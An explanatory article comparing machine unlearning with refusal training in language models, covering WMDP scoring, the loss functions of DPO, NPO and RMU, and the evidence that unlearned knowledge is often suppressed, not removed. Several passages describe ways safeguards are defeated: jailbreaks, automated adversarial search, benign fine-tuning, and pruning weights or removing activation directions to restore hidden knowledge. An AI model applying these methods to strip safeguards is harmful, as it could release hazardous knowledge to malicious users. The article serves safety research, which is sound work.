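# How similar machine unlearning and refusal training are in language models

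## Two ways to stop a model giving out dangerous knowledge

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of which describes how to do harm, such as making a virus more transmissible or breaking into a computer network. A developer who wants to release a model without releasing that knowledge has two main ways to change the model after training. Refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests, while machine unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. Whether current unlearning methods succeed in removing it, or end up doing much the same thing as refusal training, is mostly an empirical question.

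### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, and its activations show how it is using that learning on the current input.

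Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of them that most of the research below relies on. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. A model of the Llama type that appears in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$,

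$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $f_\ell$ from its feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. After the last layer a final matrix turns the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a standard function (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities.

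Layers only add to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers can therefore inspect the stream at a middle layer to see what it already contains, or alter it there and see how the output changes.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of the feed-forward layers as a kind of memory that stores facts. One set of weights detects a pattern in the residual stream, and a second set holds what to add to the stream when that pattern appears. If that is roughly right, a fact can fail to reach the output for quite different reasons. The stored content may be gone, its detector may no longer fire even though the content is intact, or the layer may still write the fact but later layers suppress it. A user typing questions sees the same wrong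 answer in each case.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge corpus, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights each time to make the actual next token more probable. The corpus includes Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, and it contains trillions of tokens, so it is nearly impossible to remove everything dangerous. Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on far less material, which the developer chooses for a purpose. Refusal training and the unlearning methods relevant here are both forms of fine-tuning.

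### Refusal training and how it fails

In refusal training, developers collect harmful requests and fine-tune the model to prefer a polite refusal over a helpful reply. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) called this the primary safeguard against malicious use in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Refusal training does not try to remove the dangerous knowledge, so anyone who gets past the refusal can obtain it.

People have got around a model's refusals using only a chat window, by rephrasing or disguising the request. These workarounds are called jailbreaks. Someone who has the weights can also have a computer search for text that defeats the refusal. Li and colleagues ran such a search against Yi-34B-Chat, an openly released model that had refused one question about biology and one about computer security. The search succeeded on both questions in fewer than 50 steps.

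Further training is the other known way to get past refusals, and anyone with the model's weights or access to a commercial fine-tuning service can do it. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on even benign data can undo refusal training. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) takes this result as its starting point. Benign data cannot teach a model about pathogens, so if the model answers dangerous questions about them after such fine-tuning, the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

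### From deleting records to removing hazards

Unlearning began as a response to a privacy problem. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to erase their data, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already trained on it. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang addressed this problem in 2015.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Let $D$ be the training data and $D_f$ the part to be deleted. Exact unlearning requires a procedure that produces weights with the same probability distribution as those of a model trained from scratch on the remaining data, $D \setminus D_f$. The definition uses distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. Retraining from scratch trivially meets the standard,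 but for a large language model it means paying for pretraining again. Here, "classical unlearning" means the aim of matching the retrained model.

Dangerous knowledge fits the definition badly. An understanding of how viruses become more virulent draws on countless papers, textbooks and web pages that nobody has listed, whereas a customer's record is a definite item. As Xu and colleagues note, facts and capabilities may derive from unknown records, and a convenient collection of texts to forget can leave some of them out. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning for much the same reason. They also worry that a model might rebuild a hazardous capability by recombining harmless knowledge it retains, a problem with no counterpart in privacy.

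Safety researchers needed a different target, and since 2024 they have mostly used a test score. Li and colleagues, a large group led from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, matters most below.

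The test is called a "proxy" because a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. Its questions instead cover material that is a precursor to the dangerous knowledge, or a neighbour or component of it. As a check, Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy measures what a model knows. It is weaker evidence of what someone could do with the model, since building a weapon also takes reasoning and laboratory work that multiple-choice questions don't test.

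Unlearning for safety uses a forget set of texts whose content the model should lose and a retain set of texts whose content it should keep. For biology, Li and colleagues' forget set consists of the scientific papers they had used to generate the WMDP-Bio questions. The unlearning procedure does not use the questions themselves, so a drop in the score must come from the model losing access to the subject rather than from memorising which answers to get wrong.

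Their method worked better when the retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles on all sorts of subjects, than when it was the ordinary biology papers they had collected for the purpose. The biology papers would seem better suited to marking the border between safe and dangerous biology, but they say that a retain set too close to the forget set lets the model relearn what it is supposed to lose. If a little general biology is enough to bring back hazardous biology, the method may not have removed it thoroughly.

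*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which proposes a newer method, still takes its forget set from WMDP and uses Wikitext as its retain set. One of its two test models is Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from 2023 that Li and colleagues also used. Much of the evidence on unlearning therefore concerns models far smaller than those that companies now sell.

### Reading knowledge from answer probabilities

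An unlearning method that ruined the model altogether would still look successful on WMDP, so researchers also check general ability. They usually use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected the questions from exams and other free sources for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Every question on MMLU and WMDP has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU, and experts are estimated to score about 90%.

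To find a model's answer to such a question, the WMDP group uses the method of Hendrycks and colleagues. The prompt gives the question and the four options and ends with "Answer:". The examiner then compares the model's scores for just four possible next tokens, A, B, C and D, and counts the highest as the answer. If the examiner instead let the model write a reply and checked which letter it gave, the examiner would learn nothing about a model that replies with an apology.

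Suppose a refusal-trained model puts 97% of its probability on the opening word of an apology and the remaining 3% on the four answer letters: 0.2% on A, 1.9% on B, 0.5% on C and 0.4% on D. Anyone chatting with the model gets a refusal, but the examiner records B because it is the most probable of the four letters. If the right letter ranks highest like this on most of the questions, the model will score well above 25%. Łucki and colleagues chose this scoring method to detect knowledge that is still present when a model refuses.

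A model can thus earn a point for an answer it would never have written. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which the correct letter is more probable than the other three, although the model's next word would have been "Zygote". The article also compares three ways of scoring MMLU. Meta's LLaMA-65B got 63.6% when the scoring compared the probabilities of the four letters and 48.8% when it compared those of the full answer texts. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same scoring method, and even then small differences are normal.

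The method also requires access to token probabilities, which many companies do not disclose to their customers. For this reason, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) went back to grading the letter that a model writes. Most unlearning studies avoid the problem by using models with public weights.

A high score shows that the model has the knowledge and that it can affect the output, but a score near 25% shows only that the knowledge does not affect the probabilities of the four answer choices under one prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may hold more knowledge than its output logits show.

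### The promise of unlearning

Together with the test, Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. Its results made unlearning look like a practical safeguard.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after RMU | MMLU before | MMLU after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
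| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

On Zephyr-7B the method wiped out about five sixths of the margin above guessing, at a cost of one point on MMLU. None of the three older methods in the comparison came close. The best of them on WMDP-Bio left the model at 43.8% and took seven points off its MMLU score. (On cybersecurity Zephyr-7B had only 44.0% to begin with, which leaves little room for a drop. Later studies tend to concentrate on biology for that reason.)

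The averages make RMU look somewhat better than it is. With 1,273 questions, guessing would score within about two and a half points of 25% nearly every time, so 31.2% is close to chance but still above it. An MMLU average over 57 subjects can also hide considerable damage to individual subjects. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions, which are ordinary exam material, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, and its score on computer security fell from 65% to 45%.

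RMU was interesting for safety, though, because it might still offer protection after other defences fail. Li and colleagues wrote that "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge" that a malicious user needs. Refusal training cannot offer this even in principle. If the claim holds, a developer can use both methods, and someone who gets past the refusals still won't get the hazardous knowledge. The first evidence was encouraging. The automated search that had broken Yi-34B's refusals in fewer than 50 steps got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. But the test covered only two questions, and other researchers had designed the attack to defeat refusals, not unlearning.

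Li and colleagues made the promise for models that stay on a company's servers, where the company controls what users can do. For models with public weights, they reported a failure. When they trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. This result is hard to interpret because the forget set contains the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. The model may have learned it again from that data, as a model that had never known it could. Or the knowledge may have been in the weights throughout, and the extra training only made it accessible again.

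Łucki and colleagues asked whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or obscures it, much as refusal training does. Removed knowledge could return only if someone taught it to the model again. If the knowledge is merely suppressed, an attacker needs only a way around the suppression, and a method that works against refusals might also work against unlearning.

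## How refusal training and unlearning change a model

Refusal training and unlearning both change a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. Software repeatedly calculates which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest and makes that change. Training therefore optimizes only what the loss measures. Commonly used losses measure a model's answers or its activations, but not whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

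Most unlearning methods add together a loss for the forget set and a loss for the retain set. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, put twelve recent methods into this form:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model departs from its old behaviour on the forget set, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model keeps its old behaviour on the retain set. Refusal training on chosen topics fits the same form, and the methods differ mainly in $\ell_f$.

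### Raising the probability of a refusal

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The logarithm of a probability is negative and falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero.

The simplest refusal training is supervised. The developer pairs each hazardous question $x$ with a refusal $y^+$ and minimises

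$$\ell_{\text{refuse}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training examples. The hazardous answer doesn't appear in the formula. It becomes less probable only because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so a refusal that takes nearly everything leaves little for the rest. Some unlearning methods train the answer "I don't know" with this same loss.

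Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also uses the answer that the developer doesn't want. Each prompt comes with a preferred answer $y^+$, here a refusal, and a rejected answer $y^-$, here the hazardous one. A frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as the baseline. Write

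$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

for the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y^+) - \beta\,\Delta(y^-)\big)\right].$$

The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The loss falls whenever the refusal becomes more likely relative to the hazardous answer.

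DPO grew out of an older procedure in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores without straying far from the reference model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score, the best possible result of that procedure is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the score. The result contains $Z(x)$, which is very expensive to compute, but $Z(x)$ cancels when one subtracts the score of one answer from that of another. They could therefore train on pairs of answers and skip the scoring model.

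The equation also describes the model DPO aims for, which is the original model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its score. Two answers with equal scores keep the same odds relative to each other. DPO's target therefore still depends on the original model's probabilities, whereas classical unlearning aims for a model that was never trained on the data.

DPO gives a pair less weight as training raises the refusal's log-probability relative to the hazardous answer's. In the gradient of the loss, each pair has the weight $\sigma(\beta\Delta(y^-) - \beta\Delta(y^+))$, which starts at one half. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the refusal's log-probability rises from $-35$ to $-5$, while the hazardous answer's doesn't change. The weight falls to $\sigma(-3)$, or about 0.047, so this pair has little further effect on training even though the hazardous answer is as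 probable as it was at the start.

Łucki and colleagues used DPO as their example of refusal training. They had GPT-4 write questions from the WMDP documents. For hazardous topics, the preferred answer was one of 80 refusals and the rejected answer was the full text of the correct option. For retain-set questions they swapped the roles, so the refusal was the rejected answer. Hazardous questions made up half of the training data, retain questions a quarter, and ordinary conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset the remaining quarter. The resulting model learned to refuse on the same narrow topics that unlearning targets, which makes it a fairer comparison than a general-purpose chatbot. Because the rejected answer to a hazardous question was always the correct one, this version of DPO could also make correct answers less likely than incorrect ones, which ordinary refusal training is less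 likely to do.

### Lowering the probability of the answer

The oldest of the common unlearning losses reverses ordinary training. Pretraining raises the probability of the training text, so gradient ascent lowers the probability of the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

This is meant to roughly undo what the model learned from those texts. But the logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can always fall further, and training keeps pushing at full strength against an answer the model would already never give. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, observed this on TOFU, a benchmark built from 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are fictitious, researchers can train one model on all of them and another without the ones to be forgotten, which gives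 them a true retrained model for comparison. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at its sixth training step, then got drastically worse, both at forgetting and at everything else. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse.

Gradient difference adds a retain loss to hold the model together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

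The second term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. It helps, but the first term still has no lower bound, and in the TOFU experiments models trained with both terms also collapsed.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), starts from the DPO loss. They treated each forget-set answer as a rejected answer $y^-$ with no preferred answer to go with it, and so dropped the term containing $y^+$:

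$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(y^-)\big)\right].$$

Apart from the constant in front, the NPO loss is the DPO loss with the refusal left out, so this branch of unlearning resembles refusal training by construction. Łucki and colleagues trained both methods on the same hazardous questions and answers, adding refusals only for DPO. NPO is stricter in that it can lower its forget loss only by making the hazardous answer less probable, whereas DPO can also lower its loss by making the refusal more probable.

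The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient of gradient ascent with a weight on each example:

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model give to the unwanted answer. At the start the two are equal and $w = 1$, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. Dividing top and bottom by $\pi_\theta^\beta$ gives a form that is easier to compute. If the answer's log-probability has fallen by $d$, then $w = 2/(1+e^{\beta d})$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight shrinks like this:

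| Fall in the answer's log-probability | Weight on the example |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.095 |
| 50 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.00009 |

A fall of 50 in log-probability multiplies the probability of the whole answer by $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. Spread evenly over 25 tokens, that is a fall of 2 per token, which leaves each token about a seventh as probable as before. The fall may instead be concentrated in the first five tokens, at 10 each. The other twenty then needn't change at all, and a model that got past the opening words could finish the answer as before. In either case, NPO's push has shrunk to about 1% of its original strength long before anything has forced the model to lose the knowledge.

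Zhang and colleagues designed the fade to prevent the collapse. In a simple classifier, they proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to its logarithm. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the fade disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. They trained their language models with AdamW, an optimiser that compensates for the overall size of the gradient, so the fade matters mostly in relation to the retain loss, which keeps pulling the model back towards its old behaviour. On TOFU, only NPO with a retain loss produced a model that still resembled the retrained one after forgetting 10% of the authors and kept most of its general ability. That is a real achievement by the classical standard, but the models were compared only on their outputs.

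In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) object to this whole family of losses. A model's token probabilities sum to one, so lowering the target token's probability must raise the probability of other tokens, and the loss doesn't specify which. The freed probability can go to a plausible wrong answer or to gibberish. They argue that these methods equate forgetting particular strings of tokens with removing the knowledge behind them, although one question and answer captures only part of that knowledge.

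They also list DPO among the methods that delete knowledge. Fan and colleagues classify it as unlearning by rejection, while Łucki and colleagues use it as their refusal-training baseline. So researchers call the same formula refusal training or unlearning depending on what they hope it will do.

### Scrambling the activations

RMU ignores answers altogether and acts on the residual stream at one layer. Besides scrambling the activations on hazardous text, it tries to keep those on other text as they were, as *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer $\ell$ when the model reads the text $x$, and $M_{\text{ref}}(x)$ those of the original model. The two losses are

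$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2\right], \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2\right].$$

The squared double bars denote squared distance. The vector $u$ has length one and a random direction that the developer draws once and keeps fixed, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector $c\,u$. At each training step, the forget loss pulls the activations on hazardous text towards $c\,u$, and the retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Li and colleagues found it sufficient to update only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it.

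An early version of RMU, which Li and colleagues called contrastive unlearn tuning, pushed activations in a direction that they took to represent not knowing a hazardous subject. To find this direction, they ran the original model on "You are a novice at" followed by the subject and "You are an expert at" followed by the same subject, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. RMU instead uses a random vector, which has no such meaning and which the later layers have not learned to interpret.

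*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that steering the activations towards the random vector lowers the model's confidence in its next token and leads it to produce wrong or nonsensical text. The method also depends on $c$ being large enough. If the activations on forget text are already longer than the target vector, the forget loss doesn't converge, which makes RMU less effective at middle and late layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for scrambling activations without regard to which of their features carry the hazardous knowledge.

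RMU's objective requires more than a changed answer. If its forget loss reached zero, every hazardous text would produce the same vector at layer $\ell$, and the later layers could not distinguish one hazardous question from another. But this information would be lost from the activations while the model reads such text. RMU trains three layers and leaves the weights of the others unchanged, so in a model with 32 layers, 29 still hold whatever information they held before.

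Circuit breaking, also known as representation rerouting, is a close relative. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* as an alternative to refusal training, which in their view leaves harmful states within reach of anyone who gets past the initial refusal. They described it as an extension of RMU and tried RMU's random target too, but found that it needed a lot of tuning. Their preferred loss turns the activations away from their original direction:

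$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(M_{\text{ref}}(x),\, M_\theta(x))\big)\right].$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when the angle is wider. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the loss stops changing the activations once the vectors are at right angles. A retain loss much like RMU's keeps other activations in place. Its weight rises from zero during training until the two losses count equally at the end.

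Zou and colleagues removed the requests from their harmful training examples and kept only the answers. The starting model already refused harmful requests, so including them would have triggered refusals and kept the model from entering the state they wanted to disrupt. They also put refusals in the retain set, which preserved the existing refusal training while they added the new safeguard.

Zou and colleagues say that the method removes hazards, by which they mean the ability to produce harmful outputs, but their loss can reach its minimum without removing any information. For example, if an activation vector of 4,096 numbers is split into pairs and each pair $(a, b)$ is replaced with $(-b, a)$, the new vector is at a right angle to the old one. The loss is then zero, yet reversing the transformation recovers the original vector exactly. A real model is unlikely to learn this exact transformation,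 but the loss would allow it. Their implementation also trains only adapters, which are small matrices that add to the original weights without altering them. As long as the adapters are kept separate from those weights, removing them restores the original model.

### Why blocking is enough

A model that has lost hazardous knowledge can behave identically, on every text in the forget and retain sets, to one that still has the knowledge in its weights but is prevented from outputting it. Refusal training, gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO compute their losses from output probabilities, so they give both models the same loss. RMU and circuit breaking compute theirs from activations, so they also give both models the same loss if the models' activations match at the measured layers. Even a loss that compared the model's outputs with those of a properly retrained model would not distinguish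 the two.

The loss does not favour erasing knowledge over blocking its use, but other features of training favour blocking. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and changes them in small steps. The retain loss penalises side effects, and the weights that store hazardous biology probably store ordinary biology too. Erasing them would then increase the retain loss, while a block can leave them unchanged.

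Blocking can also shield stored knowledge from further training. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write the output of a feed-forward layer as

$$f = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(h \cdot k_i).$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $k_i$ is a detector, $v_i$ is its stored content, and $\phi$ is a simple function that makes $m_i$ close to zero when the detector doesn't fire. By the chain rule, the gradient for $v_i$ is proportional to $m_i$. Once training has stopped the detector from firing on hazardous text, $m_i$ is close to zero on that text, so the forget loss barely changes the stored content from then on.

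Li and colleagues found with WMDP that an unlearned model also does badly on questions that were never in its training data. This could mean that unlearning does something deeper than block particular answers, but a block can generalise too. If a model learns to recognise hazardous biology as a subject, it can scramble its activations on any text about that subject. RMU requires the model to make some such distinction, because it must treat forget text and retain text differently.

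The formulas show that a low loss is not evidence of removal, but they don't prove that these methods leave knowledge in place. Training on the forget set may still damage stored content, especially with large steps or many of them. Some newer methods change the objective in response. Fan and colleagues describe extensions of RMU that use adversarial training on activations, or meta-learning against tampering, to make recovery harder.

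### The wrapper hypothesis

Two studies had looked inside small models to see what fine-tuning changes before researchers tested hazardous unlearning in this way. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed that fine-tuning usually leaves an old capability in place and adds a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. If $C$ is the old capability and $g$ the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes $g(C(x))$, so $C$ seems to have disappeared, judging only by the model's outputs.

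Jain and colleagues' main example was a small transformer that had learned to count letters. They fine-tuned it to count b's in strings that usually or always had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. After fine-tuning, it did poorly when asked to count a's. But they could restore much of that ability by deleting between 5 and 15 neurons, which they took to be the wrapper. Deleting neurons can't teach a model to count, so the old ability must have survived. The result held best when fine-tuning took small steps (a low learning rate). With larger steps, and when the model had rarely practised counting b's in pretraining, the old ability became harder to read from the activations.

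They then tried to delete a capability. They trained language models on simple children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. A control model had never seen a twist. In one version, the fine-tuned model and the control both began with twists in 12% of their stories, and both were then trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. The design is good because the control shows how fast a model learns the skill from nothing. The numbers are rough, though. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very few stories per measurement.

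Lee and colleagues studied how DPO reduces toxic language in GPT2-medium, a small model from 2019. They first located 128 content vectors in the feed-forward layers that promote toxic words, then applied DPO with polite continuations as the preferred answers. On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the weights barely changed. Each set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic vectors were still there.

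Those vectors now fired less often. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, which moved it away from the regions that trigger the toxic vectors. To check this, Lee and colleagues edited the weights to make just seven of the vectors easier to trigger, and toxicity went back to 0.458 with no further training. The original training had suppressed toxicity by keeping the vectors from firing, while leaving their content intact.

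Jain and colleagues found the change in a few neurons, often late in the model, while Lee and colleagues found small changes across many layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because DPO penalizes straying from the reference model and ordinary fine-tuning does not. Neither study involved hazardous knowledge, and toxicity is more a way of speaking than a set of facts.

Later work on larger models supports the general idea but casts some doubt on whether the wrapper is small and separate. Inspired by Jain and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues looked for the weights in Zephyr-7B on which each safeguard depends. They identified 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. Removing these weights raised the WMDP-Bio score by at least ten points in every case. Since removing weights could not have restored lost knowledge, the models must have kept at least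 some of it. But even 0.9% of seven billion weights is about 60 million, and none of the three models fully recovered its original score. Either the safeguards are only loosely localised, or the researchers also removed weights that the model needed.

The pattern may not extend to every method either. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, reports that removing a direction from the activations brought back knowledge after RMU and recovered 64% of the gap after NPO. The same test produced no confirmed recovery after gradient difference or a variant of NPO. Those two models might have lost the knowledge, or their safeguards might not depend on a single direction that this kind of test can find.

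## What functional similarity means and how it is measured

Saying that unlearning and refusal training are similar can mean that the resulting models give the same outputs, fail under the same tests, work by the same internal mechanism, or keep the same knowledge in their weights. None of these implies the others. In research on comparing neural networks, "functional similarity" refers to similarity of outputs and "representational similarity" to similarity of activations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) warns that each gives only a partial view. Even together they are too narrow for assessing safety, because models that match on ordinary inputs can differ under attack, and neither comparison covers everything stored in the weights.

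### Four claims that can come apart

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that two models with nearly the same outputs can relearn unwanted knowledge at very different speeds. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and another on the English text alone, with Korean standing for the unwanted knowledge. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. When they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the copy learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Matching outputs therefore can't explain why the first copy learned faster, so the cause must be something left in its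 weights. A language is far more diffuse than a set of facts about pathogens, but the same thing happened when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

Whether two models give the same outputs also depends on the format of the prompt. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put the WMDP questions to two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with and without the answer options. The models refused some questions without the options but almost always gave a letter when the options were included. The instruction to reply with a letter caused most of this change. The models' letter answers were about as accurate on the questions they otherwise refused as on the rest. By contrast, Łucki and colleagues' refusal-trained model does badly even when it only has to choose a letter, probably because they trained it on questions in that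 format.

Two models can fail the same test for different reasons. After enough training on hazardous papers, a refusal-trained model will answer hazardous questions, and so will a model that never knew the subject. The refusal-trained model already had the knowledge, and the training overcame its safeguard. The other model had no safeguard and learned the subject from the papers. Their responses differ before the training, when the refusal-trained model apologises and the other model guesses.

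Two models can refuse through the same mechanism and still have different knowledge. Suppose a developer gives the same refusal training to two models, only one of which was pretrained on hazardous biology. Both refusals may depend on the same direction in the activations. If a researcher removes that direction, the model trained on the biology answers correctly, while the other can only guess.

Finally, two systems can hold the same knowledge but function differently. A developer might train one copy of a model to refuse and put a separate filter in front of another. The first copy replies with an apology, while the filter returns an error message before the prompt reaches the second. Benign fine-tuning can undo the refusal training but does not change the filter.

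Established methods also show such differences. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) made three models forget topics such as Harry Potter, using gradient ascent, DPO and RMU, among other methods. They compared each model's activations on a question with its activations on the same question without the identifying names, and measured how consistent the difference was across questions. This measure distinguished RMU, which distorts activations directly, from methods that mainly change outputs, even when the resulting models' answers overlapped equally little with the correct ones.

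### Removal and suppression

Removal means the knowledge is no longer in the weights and can return only if the model learns it again. Suppression means the knowledge is still in the weights but does not normally appear in the output. Both terms apply to particular pieces of knowledge, so a method can remove some facts and suppress others.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal a formal definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

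$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine a world in which the answer was 1949 and the training texts gave that year. If unlearning would leave the same distribution of weights in both worlds, nobody could read the year from them by any method.

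This is the right ideal, but nobody can check it directly, because that would require models trained in both worlds. It also applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess from other facts. Hazardous biology often follows in part from ordinary biology, so even a model that had never read the hazardous papers would have some information about their contents.

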